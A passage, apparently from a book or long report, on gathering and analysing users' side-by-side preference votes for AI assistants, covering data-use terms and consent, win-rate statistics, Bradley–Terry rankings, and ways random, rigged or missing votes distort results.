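To find out why people disagreed, the researchers invited the participants back to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split 10–10 or 11–9, and thirteen took part. They could change their answers but kept 92.7% of them, which suggests that most of these splits reflected real differences in taste. However, they could see their earlier answers, which made it easier to give the same ones again.

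Participants' explanations often mentioned the same features, but their preferences differed. Some wanted a light background and others a dark one, and they varied in how much they wanted pictures or a single page that did everything. Two people who both liked pictures could still differ in whether they cared more about readable text or a polished page. This preference for readability or polish was quite stable. When the researchers divided the requests in half at random, participants who emphasised readability in one half usually did so in the other, with a median correlation of 0.92. The median correlation for light and dark backgrounds was 0.53, based on fewer people.

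Peng and colleagues' results suggest that some of the low agreement on quick choices in Wu and colleagues' study of designers at Apple may reflect differences in individual taste, not just a problem with the data. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of choices matched the majority's when strong and weak preferences were combined, so showing everyone the more popular design would give roughly three people in ten the one they liked less.

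The researchers therefore built a system that treats a new user as a mixture of earlier ones. The user makes eight comparisons, which takes two to three minutes, and the system gives more weight to earlier participants who chose similarly. When the user later asks for a new screen, the system finds similar pairs in the dataset and uses those participants' choices to rank the candidates. It can reuse what it learned about a person's taste for later requests, whereas UserAlign, the method described earlier for finding a favourite dinner suggestion, has to start again each time.

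Twelve new users preferred the screens it chose over those from every alternative, including screens generated from their own written descriptions of what they liked. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea behind option surfacing.

### Using a website before voting

Participants in that study spent roughly 15 to 24 seconds on each pair because they only had to look at the screens. Users comparing working websites also have to test them, since a button that looks fine may not work. This is one reason to offer two websites rather than four.

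BigCodeArena is a public site where visitors ask two anonymous models for a program and vote on the results, much as users of Google's Build Arena compare applications. The site runs both programs in a sealed-off environment and shows the results beside the code. Visitors can click around in a web page, play a game, or edit the code and see what changes. In an example from Zhuo and colleagues, both models wrote reasonable-looking code for a photo gallery, but running it made it obvious that only one gallery worked well.

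Like Copilot Arena, the site shows the two results together. It waits until both models have finished writing and both programs have run. Otherwise, a well-written program might appear second merely because it needs to install more software.

Visitors can vote for either program, declare a tie or say that both are bad. Over five months in 2025, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations from just over 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes, excluding conversations in which the visitor sent only one message or never ran the code. This ensured that the remaining voters had tried the programs, but it also removed anyone who got a good program on the first attempt and left satisfied. The researchers also recruited 15 volunteer experts and required them to send at least two messages, so the votes come disproportionately from people who were there to test models.

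A newer and slightly larger set comes from Code Arena, a similar site run by the company behind Chatbot Arena. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes this set, Arena Webdev Preferences, which contains 6,858 comparisons between websites from July 2026. The websites include games, simulations, shop and brand pages, and tools for handling data. A typical one has about 1,500 lines of code, which few voters would want to read.

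The researchers filtered the votes heavily:

| Filter | What it removes | What goes missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | Votes without a winner | How often the websites seemed equally good |
| Both websites build successfully | Pairs in which one never ran | How often each model fails completely |
| More than 5% of characters differ | Near-copies | Small changes in code with large effects |
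| 60 seconds to 10 minutes before the vote | Hasty votes and abandoned tabs | Obvious winners and very thorough testers |

These choices are reasonable for studying taste in working websites. They make the set less suitable for deciding which model to release, because a model's score wouldn't drop if it produced a blank page every tenth time. The difference filter compares code rather than what the user sees. A one-line correction can make a broken button work, and rewriting half the file may not change how the page looks or behaves.

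The time limits are also only a rough test of use. The clock runs from the model's last message to the vote, a median of 188 seconds. The filter can therefore keep a vote from someone who was away from the screen for a minute and drop one from someone who saw within ten seconds that a game wouldn't start. The researchers also left out users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other European countries, so the votes provide no evidence of whether tastes there differ.

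Chi and colleagues had language models predict which website people had chosen, to test whether information about a website in use adds anything to its appearance. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, was right 65.6% of the time when given only the code, 67.6% when also given a screenshot of the opening page, and 69.1% when given a recording of an AI agent using each website for up to 30 steps. GPT 5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, did about equally well in all three conditions. The researchers suspect that it reads code well but makes poor use of pictures.

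The gains from recordings were small, but across the models tested they were largest for simulations and games, where movement matters. In a separate experiment on 3,327 pairs of games, the researchers trained reward models without giving them any code. The models were right 64.4% of the time when given only the first frame of a recording and 69.3% when given all 26. Sharper screenshots made almost no difference, so the missing information was in the later frames. A still picture can't show a character's legs moving out of step with its motion or the game freezing between levels.

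The same paper includes a more direct test of whether software works. The researchers turned users' complaints about games into 412 requirements, such as that the player must be able to stand on a platform, and asked models which requirements each game met. Models that could play the game recognised 71.1% of the unmet requirements, compared with 63.0% for models that only read the code. The two groups did about equally well on requirements the games met. Because the requirements came from players' complaints, the test favours faults that show up in play. Reading the code might work better for faults that players rarely see, such as a password stored where anyone could find it.

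The 69.1% accuracy may reflect disagreement among voters rather than models' poor understanding of what people want from a website. If voters on Code Arena disagreed as much as the people who judged the phone screens, even a model that always knew the more popular website would be right only about 70% of the time. Code Arena voters may agree more than that, since whether a game runs is less a matter of taste than whether its menu should be dark. Having several people vote on the same pair of websites would show how much they agree.

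## Telling users what their choice is used for

Visitors to a comparison site such as Code Arena know that they are testing models, but a tenant who asks ChatGPT for a letter may click one of two drafts just to get on with sending it. Under the companies' terms, the developer may receive the rest of the conversation along with the feedback.

### What a click hands over

ChatGPT has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which lets OpenAI train on a person's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it is on by default for personal accounts, including the paid Plus and Pro plans. If the tenant has turned it off, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations, but according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it may still train on the entire conversation associated with any feedback they give. That could include the tenant's address,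 the landlord's name and an earlier message about a child's asthma. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it also includes messages the tenant writes after the click.

It is also unclear whether picking a reply counts as feedback. OpenAI gives the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an example, but neither page mentions a choice between two replies, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) do not define "feedback." One version of the comparison screen did read "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT," so someone who picks a reply there has probably given feedback in OpenAI's sense. This doesn't show that OpenAI trains on such conversations, since the best public evidence on side-by-side picks still concerns testing. But a user who has opted out is safer assuming that it could.

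Users can easily miss the exception for feedback from people who have opted out of training. In March 2026, OpenAI's main website had another page with the same title, where the company promised not to train on new conversations after an opt-out but did not mention the exception. Someone who read only that page would not learn that their vote could still be used for training.

Other companies make similar exceptions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that the company "will" train on material that users give feedback about, even if they have opted out. xAI (2025) reserves the right to train on feedback from users of its assistant, Grok, who have opted out of training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* makes an exception for people who have turned off Keep activity, the setting that saves their chats and lets Google train on them.

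| Product | What can go with the feedback | What the company calls feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The whole conversation | Thumbs, as an example |
| Claude | The whole conversation | "Rating an Output", with thumbs as an example |
| Gemini, with Keep activity off | The last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps | Feedback in general |
| Grok on X | The conversation and related data | Thumbs, as an example |
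| Google AI Studio | The conversation, uploaded files, all the options shown and technical details | Ratings, comments and side-by-side votes |

The entry for Grok comes from X, the social network that offers it. On its own site, xAI mentions only the feedback itself. Of the five, only Google AI Studio mentions side-by-side votes in its terms. Anthropic's phrase "rating an Output" would probably cover such votes too, if Claude offers them.

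Google says Gemini's 24-hour period covers a user's "chats", which could include a conversation about a medical problem from the same morning as the letter. Anthropic, by contrast, says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it does not combine feedback with a user's other conversations.

Feedback can also outlast the conversation it came from. When a user deletes an ordinary Claude chat, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days but keeps feedback data for five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?* Google keeps feedback that its reviewers have read, and the associated conversations, for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat history. Both companies disconnect this material from the user's account, but that doesn't remove the name and address at the top of the tenant's letter. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive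 data, which should catch some of these details.

Employees who give feedback may share material that belongs to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' conversations by default, but Anthropic may do so if someone at the business sends feedback with the thumbs buttons. A lawyer who rated a summary of a client's contract this way could make that conversation available for training. OpenAI lets organisations that use its models through their own software manage feedback sharing centrally, which seems safer than relying on each employee to know the rule.

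### Choosing a letter without meaning to vote

The companies' terms make more sense for thumbs than for side-by-side choices. In 2024, when Anthropic did not train on users' conversations by default, ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gave the company "explicit permission" to train on a response. Treating a rating as permission is reasonable because the user already has the answer and doesn't need the button to continue, so someone who presses it probably wants to tell the company something.

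Picking between two drafts is different because the user gets a draft they can use. The tenant clicks the blunt draft because they want to send it, and would click the same button if nobody were collecting votes. The developer can't tell from the click whether the tenant also meant to send feedback, let alone to make an exception to their choice about training.

Google tells AI Studio users not to submit feedback on conversations that contain sensitive, confidential or personal information. A letter to a landlord almost always contains personal information, so a tenant drafting one could follow the rule only by not voting on the responses. The tenant would also have to know the rule, and someone halfway through a letter is unlikely to check a policy page.

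The users with the most to lose may also be the least likely to stop and read an explanation of how their choice is used. Young, who complained about interruptions, saw a comparison while discussing his father's Alzheimer's. A person in that position is thinking about the conversation, which also contains information about someone who never used the assistant and can't opt out.

### What real agreement would need

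A pick counts as agreement only if the user knows before clicking what it will do. A label such as "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better" gives the purpose but doesn't mention that the conversation may be used. For someone who has turned training off, the screen could show "If you vote, we may use this whole conversation to train our models, even though you have opted out." Some people would then stop voting, and the developer would lose their votes, but these people would not have agreed had they known.

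The notice has to come before the vote because the effects are hard to undo. Anthropic says that turning off its model-improvement setting does not remove a person's data from training runs already under way or from models it has already trained. The same would be true of a conversation that entered training through a vote.

Users should also be able to read both drafts, copy either one and carry on without sending feedback. A skip button does not achieve this if it removes the draft they wanted, or if they can continue from that draft only by voting for it. The screen could have one button for continuing with a draft and another for sending the vote. This adds a click, but it separates people who meant to give an opinion from people who were just choosing a draft. An easy way to skip also improves the votes, as the discussion of buttons showed.

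With only a skip button, someone who never wants to take part would have to press it every time. Bard offered an opt-out in 2023, but OpenAI's list of ChatGPT data controls includes no setting to stop comparisons. A natural place for one would be beside "Improve the model for everyone", which already applies to a signed-in user's account on web and mobile.

OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, and a parent can control whether it trains on conversations in a linked teen account. OpenAI doesn't explain whether feedback from the teenager overrides the parent's choice. It could avoid this problem by turning off comparisons whenever a parent turns off training.

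Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has a better arrangement, although it collects ratings of a session and not choices between replies. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a survey that asks "How is Claude doing this session?" and records only the rating. Claude Code may then ask separately whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. The user can answer yes, no or "Don't ask again", and the software uploads nothing unless the answer is yes. Anthropic keeps shared transcripts for up to six months and says it cannot use them to train its models. "Don't ask again" stops only the question about transcripts. To stop the survey itself, the user has to change a technical setting, which is reasonable to expect of programmers but not of most ChatGPT users.

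A chat assistant could split its comparison in the same way. To calculate a win rate, OpenAI needs to know which model version the tenant picked, but it doesn't need the letter. To train a reward model, it needs the request and both drafts. The screen could record the vote alone, then ask separately for permission to use the conversation. If people said no, the developer couldn't look back at the text to learn why a draft had lost. It might not notice, for example, that one of the drafts was a piece of the user's own chat log.

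The second question matters most for people who have opted out of training, since OpenAI may already train on everyone else's conversations. A developer could ask it only of them, or never show them comparisons. Excluding them is simpler and protects them fully, but it leaves their opinions out of the test, and people who care about privacy may want different things from an assistant.

### Consent and the law

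In the EU and the UK, Google relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using chats and feedback to improve its models. This basis allows a company to use personal data without asking first, unless the person's interests and rights outweigh the company's reasons. People may have a right to object, and Google provides a form for doing so. In the same regions, Google relies on consent for features such as Memory and for using people's voice recordings to improve its services.

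Google could therefore argue that a vote in Gemini doesn't legally require consent. Being able to object protects the tenant less than being asked for consent, because the tenant has to find out about the use and then write to the company. It also doesn't help the tenant know, when clicking, what the vote will be used for.

If a company relies on consent, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A click that the tenant understood as choosing a letter would probably not meet that standard, because it would not be specific to training, and a tenant who didn't know about the conversation would not be informed.

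Where the user lives also affects what OpenAI may do with feedback. Its general terms let it use feedback "without restriction or compensation to you", while its *Europe Terms of Use* limit the use to providing, maintaining, developing and improving its services. Training a model easily falls within that limit, so the narrower wording would make little difference to how OpenAI could use the tenant's letter.

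### The complaint about unpaid testing

Some users object to the work itself, whatever happens to their data. The person who started *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* refused to do "testing for you for free". They also pasted in GPT-4o's opinion that companies in any other industry pay their testers and focus groups.

Reading a second reply of 200 words takes a user about 50 seconds at 240 words a minute. A million such comparisons would take about 14,000 hours, roughly what seven people work in a year. A developer would have to pay hired raters for those hours. OpenAI and Anthropic state in their terms that they owe users nothing for feedback.

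OpenAI would presumably answer that users get a better product in return. It says that training on people's content makes its models more accurate and better at solving their particular problems. This is partly true, and some users also get a better letter from the second draft. But everyone gets the improved model, including people who skip every comparison, and one vote has almost no effect on it. The promise of a better ChatGPT may be a good reason to help, but it doesn't justify requiring people to do so.

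The comparison with focus groups is only partly fair. People in a focus group are there for the company's benefit, while the tenant came for a letter and got one. But people in a focus group have agreed to take part and know when the session starts. That seems a more serious difference than the difference in pay, especially for subscribers, who already pay for the service they are being asked to test.

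Paying chat users for each pick would give them a reason to click without reading. Midjourney offered free GPU time for rating images, which attracted people who rated them with automated tools. The forum user asked only for a way to turn the comparisons off, not for money.

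## Turning votes into a result

Suppose a developer shows 1,000 people one reply from the old version of its assistant and one from the new, and 550 of them pick the new version's reply. The new version's win rate is 55%. Another 1,000 people would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the developer should also report a margin of error. For a win rate $\hat p$ from $n$ votes, the simplest 95% confidence interval is

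$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval here is 55% plus or minus 3.1 points, or about 52% to 58%. If the developer repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. The whole interval lies above 50%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the lead. With only 100 votes, the same win rate would give an interval of 45% to 65%, and the old version could easily be better.

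The simple formula is unreliable when votes are few or lopsided. For nine wins out of ten, it gives an interval of 71% to 109%, but a win rate can't exceed 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, a corrected version that gives 60% to 98% for the ten votes and still gives 52% to 58% for the thousand.

Both formulas assume that the developer decided in advance when to stop. A developer that checks every day and stops as soon as the interval excludes 50% will eventually find a winner even if the two versions are identical.

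### Ranking several models

A developer with many models can rank them without collecting votes on every pair. The Bradley–Terry model gives each one a strength score $s$ and predicts that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

This is the formula given earlier for reward models, but with a score for each model instead of each reply. Only the differences between scores matter, so the developer can set one score to zero.

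If model B beats model A in 60% of votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and B's score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than A's. If model C beats B in 60% of votes, C's score is another 0.41 higher. With A's score set to zero, C's is about 0.81, and the formula predicts that C would beat A 69% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

Now suppose the developer collects 1,000 votes on each of the three pairs, and C beats A only 60% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the scores that make the actual votes most probable. With this formula, those scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. C won 1,200 of its 2,000 comparisons, B won 1,000 and A won 800, which gives scores of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. With these scores, the formula predicts that B beats A and C beats B 57% of the time, and that C beats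 A 63% of the time. All three predictions are off by about three percentage points.

A single score per model can also hide cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, all three get the same score. The developer should therefore compare the win rates the scores predict with the raw win rates before relying on the ranking.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public comparison site uses the formula. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models. It more often chooses pairs whose results are still uncertain, then gives votes on those pairs less weight so that the extra votes don't distort the scores. In simulations, choosing pairs this way reduced the votes needed to estimate the win rates from 6,800 to 4,400, but reduced those needed for the scores only from 17,200 to 16,400. Each score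 has an interval, and a model's rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

### Ties and older votes

The basic formula has no place for ties. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, and a developer can also leave ties out. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a third approach, the Rao–Kupper model, which predicts how often ties occur:

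$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\,\pi_j}$$

Here $\pi = e^s$ is a model's strength, and a larger $\nu$ makes ties more common. With $\nu = 1.5$, two equally strong models each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. If one is twice as strong, it wins 57%, loses 25% and ties 18%.

This approach assumes that closely matched models tie more often, contrary to the findings of Tang and colleagues described earlier. In their tests, leaving ties out of the ratings improved predictions by a relative 3% for Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, but by only about 1% for Bradley–Terry. Removing the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. A developer comparing just two versions can avoid deciding how to treat ties by reporting wins, losses and ties separately.

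Chen and colleagues found that voters' standards rose over time, so votes for "both are bad" need more care when they come from different months. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so recruiting new voters would not restore the old standard. Win rates between the same two models were much steadier, so pooling them across months is safer.

### Training a reward model on the same formula

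Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate one score per model from thousands of votes. A reward model uses the same formula, but its task is harder because it has to score replies that weren't in its training data, and that data often has only one vote per pair of replies.

Training reduces a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the person's choice. If the chosen reply scored one point higher than the other, P is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If it scored one point lower, P is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. Votes that contradict the current scores therefore change them most. This helps correct errors in the reward model, but it also gives a careless click against a clear favourite more effect than even a careful vote for it.

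*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes training on a fixed set of preference pairs from collecting new pairs during training. An assistant already in use can collect new pairs, so that users vote on replies the current model writes.

The formula also assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that ignoring differences between people can bias the reward model. The bias gets worse if some kinds of people vote more often than others.

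### When some voters click at random

Suppose 60% of users prefer the new version's reply to the old version's, but 30% of voters click without reading. The new reply gets 60% of the careful voters' votes, and the careless voters split evenly, so it gets 57% of all votes (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%).

B's lead over an even split has shrunk from ten points to seven, so the developer needs $(10/7)^2$, or about two times, as many votes to detect it. An 80% chance of detecting the lead now requires about 400 votes instead of 200. With enough votes, though, purely random clicks won't make the less popular version win.

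Random votes can change a long ranking in which many models have similar scores. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and replaced some of them with random ones. With 10% random votes, two of the three models they followed moved five places. Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th.

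With 5% random votes, however, Llama-2-13B fell two places. A model that drops and then climbs as the share of random votes rises probably had no stable rank to begin with. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also could not estimate how many Chatbot Arena voters click at random, so the 10% rate of random votes is only an illustration.

### When most people don't vote

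Random clicks make a real lead look smaller. Non-response, which means users seeing a comparison and not voting, can reverse it.

Suppose 10,000 users see replies A and B. Of these, 8,000 mildly prefer A, and 5% of them vote, giving A 400 votes. The other 2,000 strongly prefer B, and 30% of them vote, giving B 600. B wins with 60% of the votes, although 80% of users prefer A.

The confidence interval doesn't account for this error. It runs from 57% to 63%, well above 50%. If the developer showed the pair to 100,000 users, B would win 6,000 to 4,000 and the interval would narrow to between 59% and 61%, but the 60% figure would be just as wrong.

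If the developer knew the voting rates of users who prefer A and users who prefer B, it could work backwards from the votes. With 400 votes at a rate of 5%, 8,000 users prefer A, and with 600 votes at a rate of 30%, 2,000 prefer B. But the developer can see only the overall rate of 10%. Without assumptions about the 9,000 people who didn't vote, it knows only that between 6% and 96% of users prefer B.

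B might still be the better choice if the people who prefer it care much more than those who prefer A. But the developer can't learn that from the win rate, and would be wrong to announce that 60% of users prefer B. The problem is likely to be serious wherever few people vote, as in Copilot Arena, where about one pair in 200 led to a vote.

### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. They used an approximation to find votes likely to change the top rank, then removed them and recalculated the ranking to confirm that it had changed.

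| Ranking | Results removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The second-placed one had lost once to the model in 43rd place and once to the model in 45th. Under the ranking formula, a strong model is almost certain to beat such weak ones, so each loss lowered its score a lot. Removing those two votes moved it into first place.

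This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes to remove. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The basketball results also show that a ranking can be fragile without any careless voters, because the top two are close. The sensible conclusion is that the votes don't show which of the two GPT-4 versions is better.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings are more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also ranks only six models, and the researchers found that rankings are more robust when the scores are further apart.

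A direct comparison of two versions is easier to check. In the example at the start, the new version won 550 to 450, so someone would have to remove 101 of its wins, about 10% of all votes, to put the old version ahead.

People can also cast dishonest votes to change a model's rank. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated vote rigging using about 1.7 million past Chatbot Arena votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*). *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends verifying voters' identities, limiting how often they can vote and better detecting malicious activity.

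### Whether users agree with experts

Honest voters who read both replies can still miss mistakes. To find out how often, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a random sample of Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. The students didn't know which model wrote which reply. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison.

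The original voters agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases. Two experts agreed with each other in 90% of cases for one of the weaker models and 79% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the comparisons. Against Llama-2-13B, the voters preferred it 81% of the time and one expert 89% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people who chose at random in those proportions would agree on 0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11, or about 74% of comparisons. The voters agreed with that expert on 73%. They agreed with the other expert on 78%, a few points above chance. The voters identified the stronger model, but the study gives much weaker evidence that they could tell which individual answers were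 better.

The difference matters for reward models, which learn from individual pairs. It also matters for a developer whose old and new versions are closely matched, who can't count on either one winning 80% of the time.

Experts also disagree when a question has no correct answer. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time, could ask the researchers for clarification, and rated features such as reasoning and writing style separately. Even so, their agreement ranged from slightly below chance to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The researchers call such votes arbitrary but argue against treating them as noise, because an even split may show that two models serve people equally well.

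Careless voters are hard to identify by how often they disagree with others, because a student who thought hard about education policy could disagree as often as someone who clicked at random.

### Feedback in ordinary conversations

Some researchers have looked for feedback in users' next messages instead of asking for votes. Someone who replies "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" was probably not satisfied with the first plot. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in logs from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a project that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations.

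The measured frequency of this feedback depends on what counts as feedback. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found no explicit feedback in about 82% of them and negative feedback in 17%, which leaves about 1% for praise. Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages they labelled from WildChat. Their sample was small, but both studies found that praise was rare.

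Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, on the feedback, encouraging replies that people liked and discouraging those they disliked. This improved Mistral-7B on a set of short test questions but made Vicuna-7B worse on longer and harder ones.

They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, then trained the small models on the rewrites. On the short questions, Vicuna scored 6.9 when GPT-4o mini used WildChat users' complaints to write the new replies, and 6.4 when it ignored them. On the harder questions, Vicuna scored 23 with the complaints and 28 without. The researchers suggest that the harder questions already state clearly what the user wants, so learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow instructions less closely.

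Some of the feedback also rewards the wrong behaviour. In the Chatbot Arena logs, many messages that led to praise came from people trying to get a model to do something harmful. *WildReward* found users complaining about correct refusals.

A side-by-side choice is easier to interpret because the user sees both replies and picks one. But a user who wants help with something harmful will still pick the reply that provides it.

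### From public arenas to a working assistant

The evidence on random votes, rigged votes and agreement with experts comes from public arenas, mainly Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues expected its visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Liu and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena conversations were shorter than WildChat's and contained more odd or poorly defined requests.

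The arithmetic applies to any set of votes, but the rates may differ in a chat assistant. Careless clicks may well be more common there, because the tenant with the broken boiler came for a letter, while an arena visitor came to compare models and has some reason to read both answers. But the tenant knows the landlord and can judge the letter's tone better than a stranger could.

Rigging is probably less of a problem in an assistant, because users can't usually choose when a comparison appears and there is no public ranking for a rival company to climb. Non-response is probably worse, since most people using an assistant are there to do something other than compare responses.

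Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as an open question whether preferences collected in a professional setting carry over to ordinary users. A developer therefore can't rely on evidence from paid raters and has to measure the quality of the votes it collects.

### Checking the votes

The developer should choose its checks and any filters before looking at the win rate. Otherwise, it may be tempted to keep whichever filter produces the result it wanted.

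The first check is to show a few users two identical replies, one labeled "old" in the software's records and the other "new". The new version should win about 50% of the time. If it wins 54% of 2,000 such votes, the software is probably recording them wrongly or always putting the new version on the more popular side. If there is a tie button, people who pick a winner anyway may not be reading the replies.

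Pairs with an obvious winner can be used to estimate how many people click at random. Random clickers get these pairs wrong half the time, so doubling the error rate gives a rough estimate of their share. In RSI Arena, voters failed two of 102 such checks, which suggests that about 4% were clicking at random. Identical pairs don't work for this when there are only two buttons, because careful voters have to guess as well. Pairs with an obvious winner are better suited to volunteers, though, because a chat assistant would have to give a bad answer to someone who needed a good one.

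The second check is to show the same person the same pair again later, with the sides swapped. Someone who always clicks the left-hand reply will contradict themselves every time, and someone who clicks at random will do so half the time. If 30% of voters click at random and the rest never change their minds, 85% of the repeated votes will match.

Matching votes don't prove that the person judged what the developer had in mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". People may also repeat a vote because they remember it, or change it for a good reason. In an assistant, the tenant may have sent the letter by the time the pair appears again, so this check also works better with volunteers or paid raters.

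Removing inconsistent raters can have a large effect on the results. When the same paper tested this on ratings of how harmful prompts were, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are more accurate. People may answer inconsistently because they find a question difficult, so the filter can also remove raters who saw reasons for either answer.

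The third check is how long the person took to vote. Someone who votes after three seconds can't have read two 200-word replies, but they may have seen enough to choose. The one-minute minimum in Arena Webdev Preferences could therefore remove good votes.

Suppose 1,000 people vote, 300 of them within five seconds. Of the fast voters, 100 click at random and give the new version 50 votes. The other 200 notice that one reply is in the wrong language and pick the other one, which is the new version's in 180 cases. The 700 slower voters prefer the new version 55% of the time, which adds 385 votes.

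With every vote included, the new version wins 61.5%. Without the random clicks, it would win 62.8%. If the developer removes all the fast votes, the figure falls to 55%, so the filter distorts the result far more than the careless votes did. A fixed time limit also removes more votes on short replies, which people can read quickly, and fails to remove careless votes from people who left the screen and came back.

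Looking at the fast votes separately is safer. If they split evenly between the versions, or mostly go to one side of the screen, many are probably careless. If they strongly favour one version whichever side it is on, they are informative and the developer should keep them.

The fourth check is the number of votes per user. If 100 people cast ten votes each, their 1,000 votes are worth fewer than 1,000 votes from different people, because each person's votes tend to resemble one another. When $n$ votes come in groups of $m$, and the correlation between one person's votes is $\rho$, they are worth about

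$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 votes are worth about 526. The interval around a 55% win rate then widens from 52–58% to about 51–59%.

Counting votes per user also reveals automated voting and people who vote far more than everyone else. The developer can limit how many of each person's votes count, but this won't stop someone with several accounts. Counting only one vote per person also changes the win rate from a measure of the average comparison, in which heavy users count for more, to a measure of the average voter.

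Chatbot Arena also compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. In a small test with 25 suspicious users and 25 normal ones, this method flagged 13 of the suspicious users and one normal user. Some of the 12 it missed behaved strangely only part of the time. The method could also flag an honest person with unusual tastes, so the developer should look at a flagged person's other behaviour before removing their votes.

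These four checks cover only the votes people cast, so they don't address non-response. The fifth check is to compare people who voted with those who saw the comparison but didn't vote, using information the developer has about both groups, such as device, language, type of request and how often they use the assistant.

In the earlier example, suppose the 2,000 people who strongly preferred B were the only programmers. The developer would see that programmers were 20% of the people shown the comparison but cast 60% of the votes. It could then weight each group's votes to match the group's share of those shown the comparison, and B's share would fall from 60% to the correct 20%.

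Real groups won't be so clearly divided. If programmers and other users had the same mix of preferences and the same voting habits, their votes would look alike, and weighting the two groups would not change the result. People who felt strongly about B would still be overrepresented, because the developer has no record of how strongly anyone feels and so can't weight for it.

The developer can also pick some non-voters at random and ask them again, perhaps with a small reward for answering. In the example, only 16% of the non-voters prefer B, compared with 60% of the voters, so even a modest number of answers would reveal the problem. Some people will ignore the second request too, and those who answer for the reward may not read carefully. An A/B test doesn't depend on anyone voting, because the developer can compare what everyone in each group does next, but it won't show which of two responses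 a particular non-voter would have preferred.

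## Separating style from substance in the votes

The look of a reply may still sway voters who miss a factual error, as some did on Chatbot Arena. Suppose the tenant asks whether they can stop paying rent until the landlord fixes the boiler. One reply correctly warns, in 80 words, that this could get them evicted. The other takes 250 words, opens with sympathy about the cold, has a heading for each point and confidently tells them to go ahead. The tenant notices the length, headings and warm opening almost at once, but checking which reply is right about the law could take half an hour.

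If most people pick the longer reply, the win rate doesn't show whether they liked its advice or its presentation. Style control is a statistical adjustment that tries to separate the two. It estimates how much of the win rate is associated with length, formatting and similar features, and subtracts that part.

### Seeing two replies together

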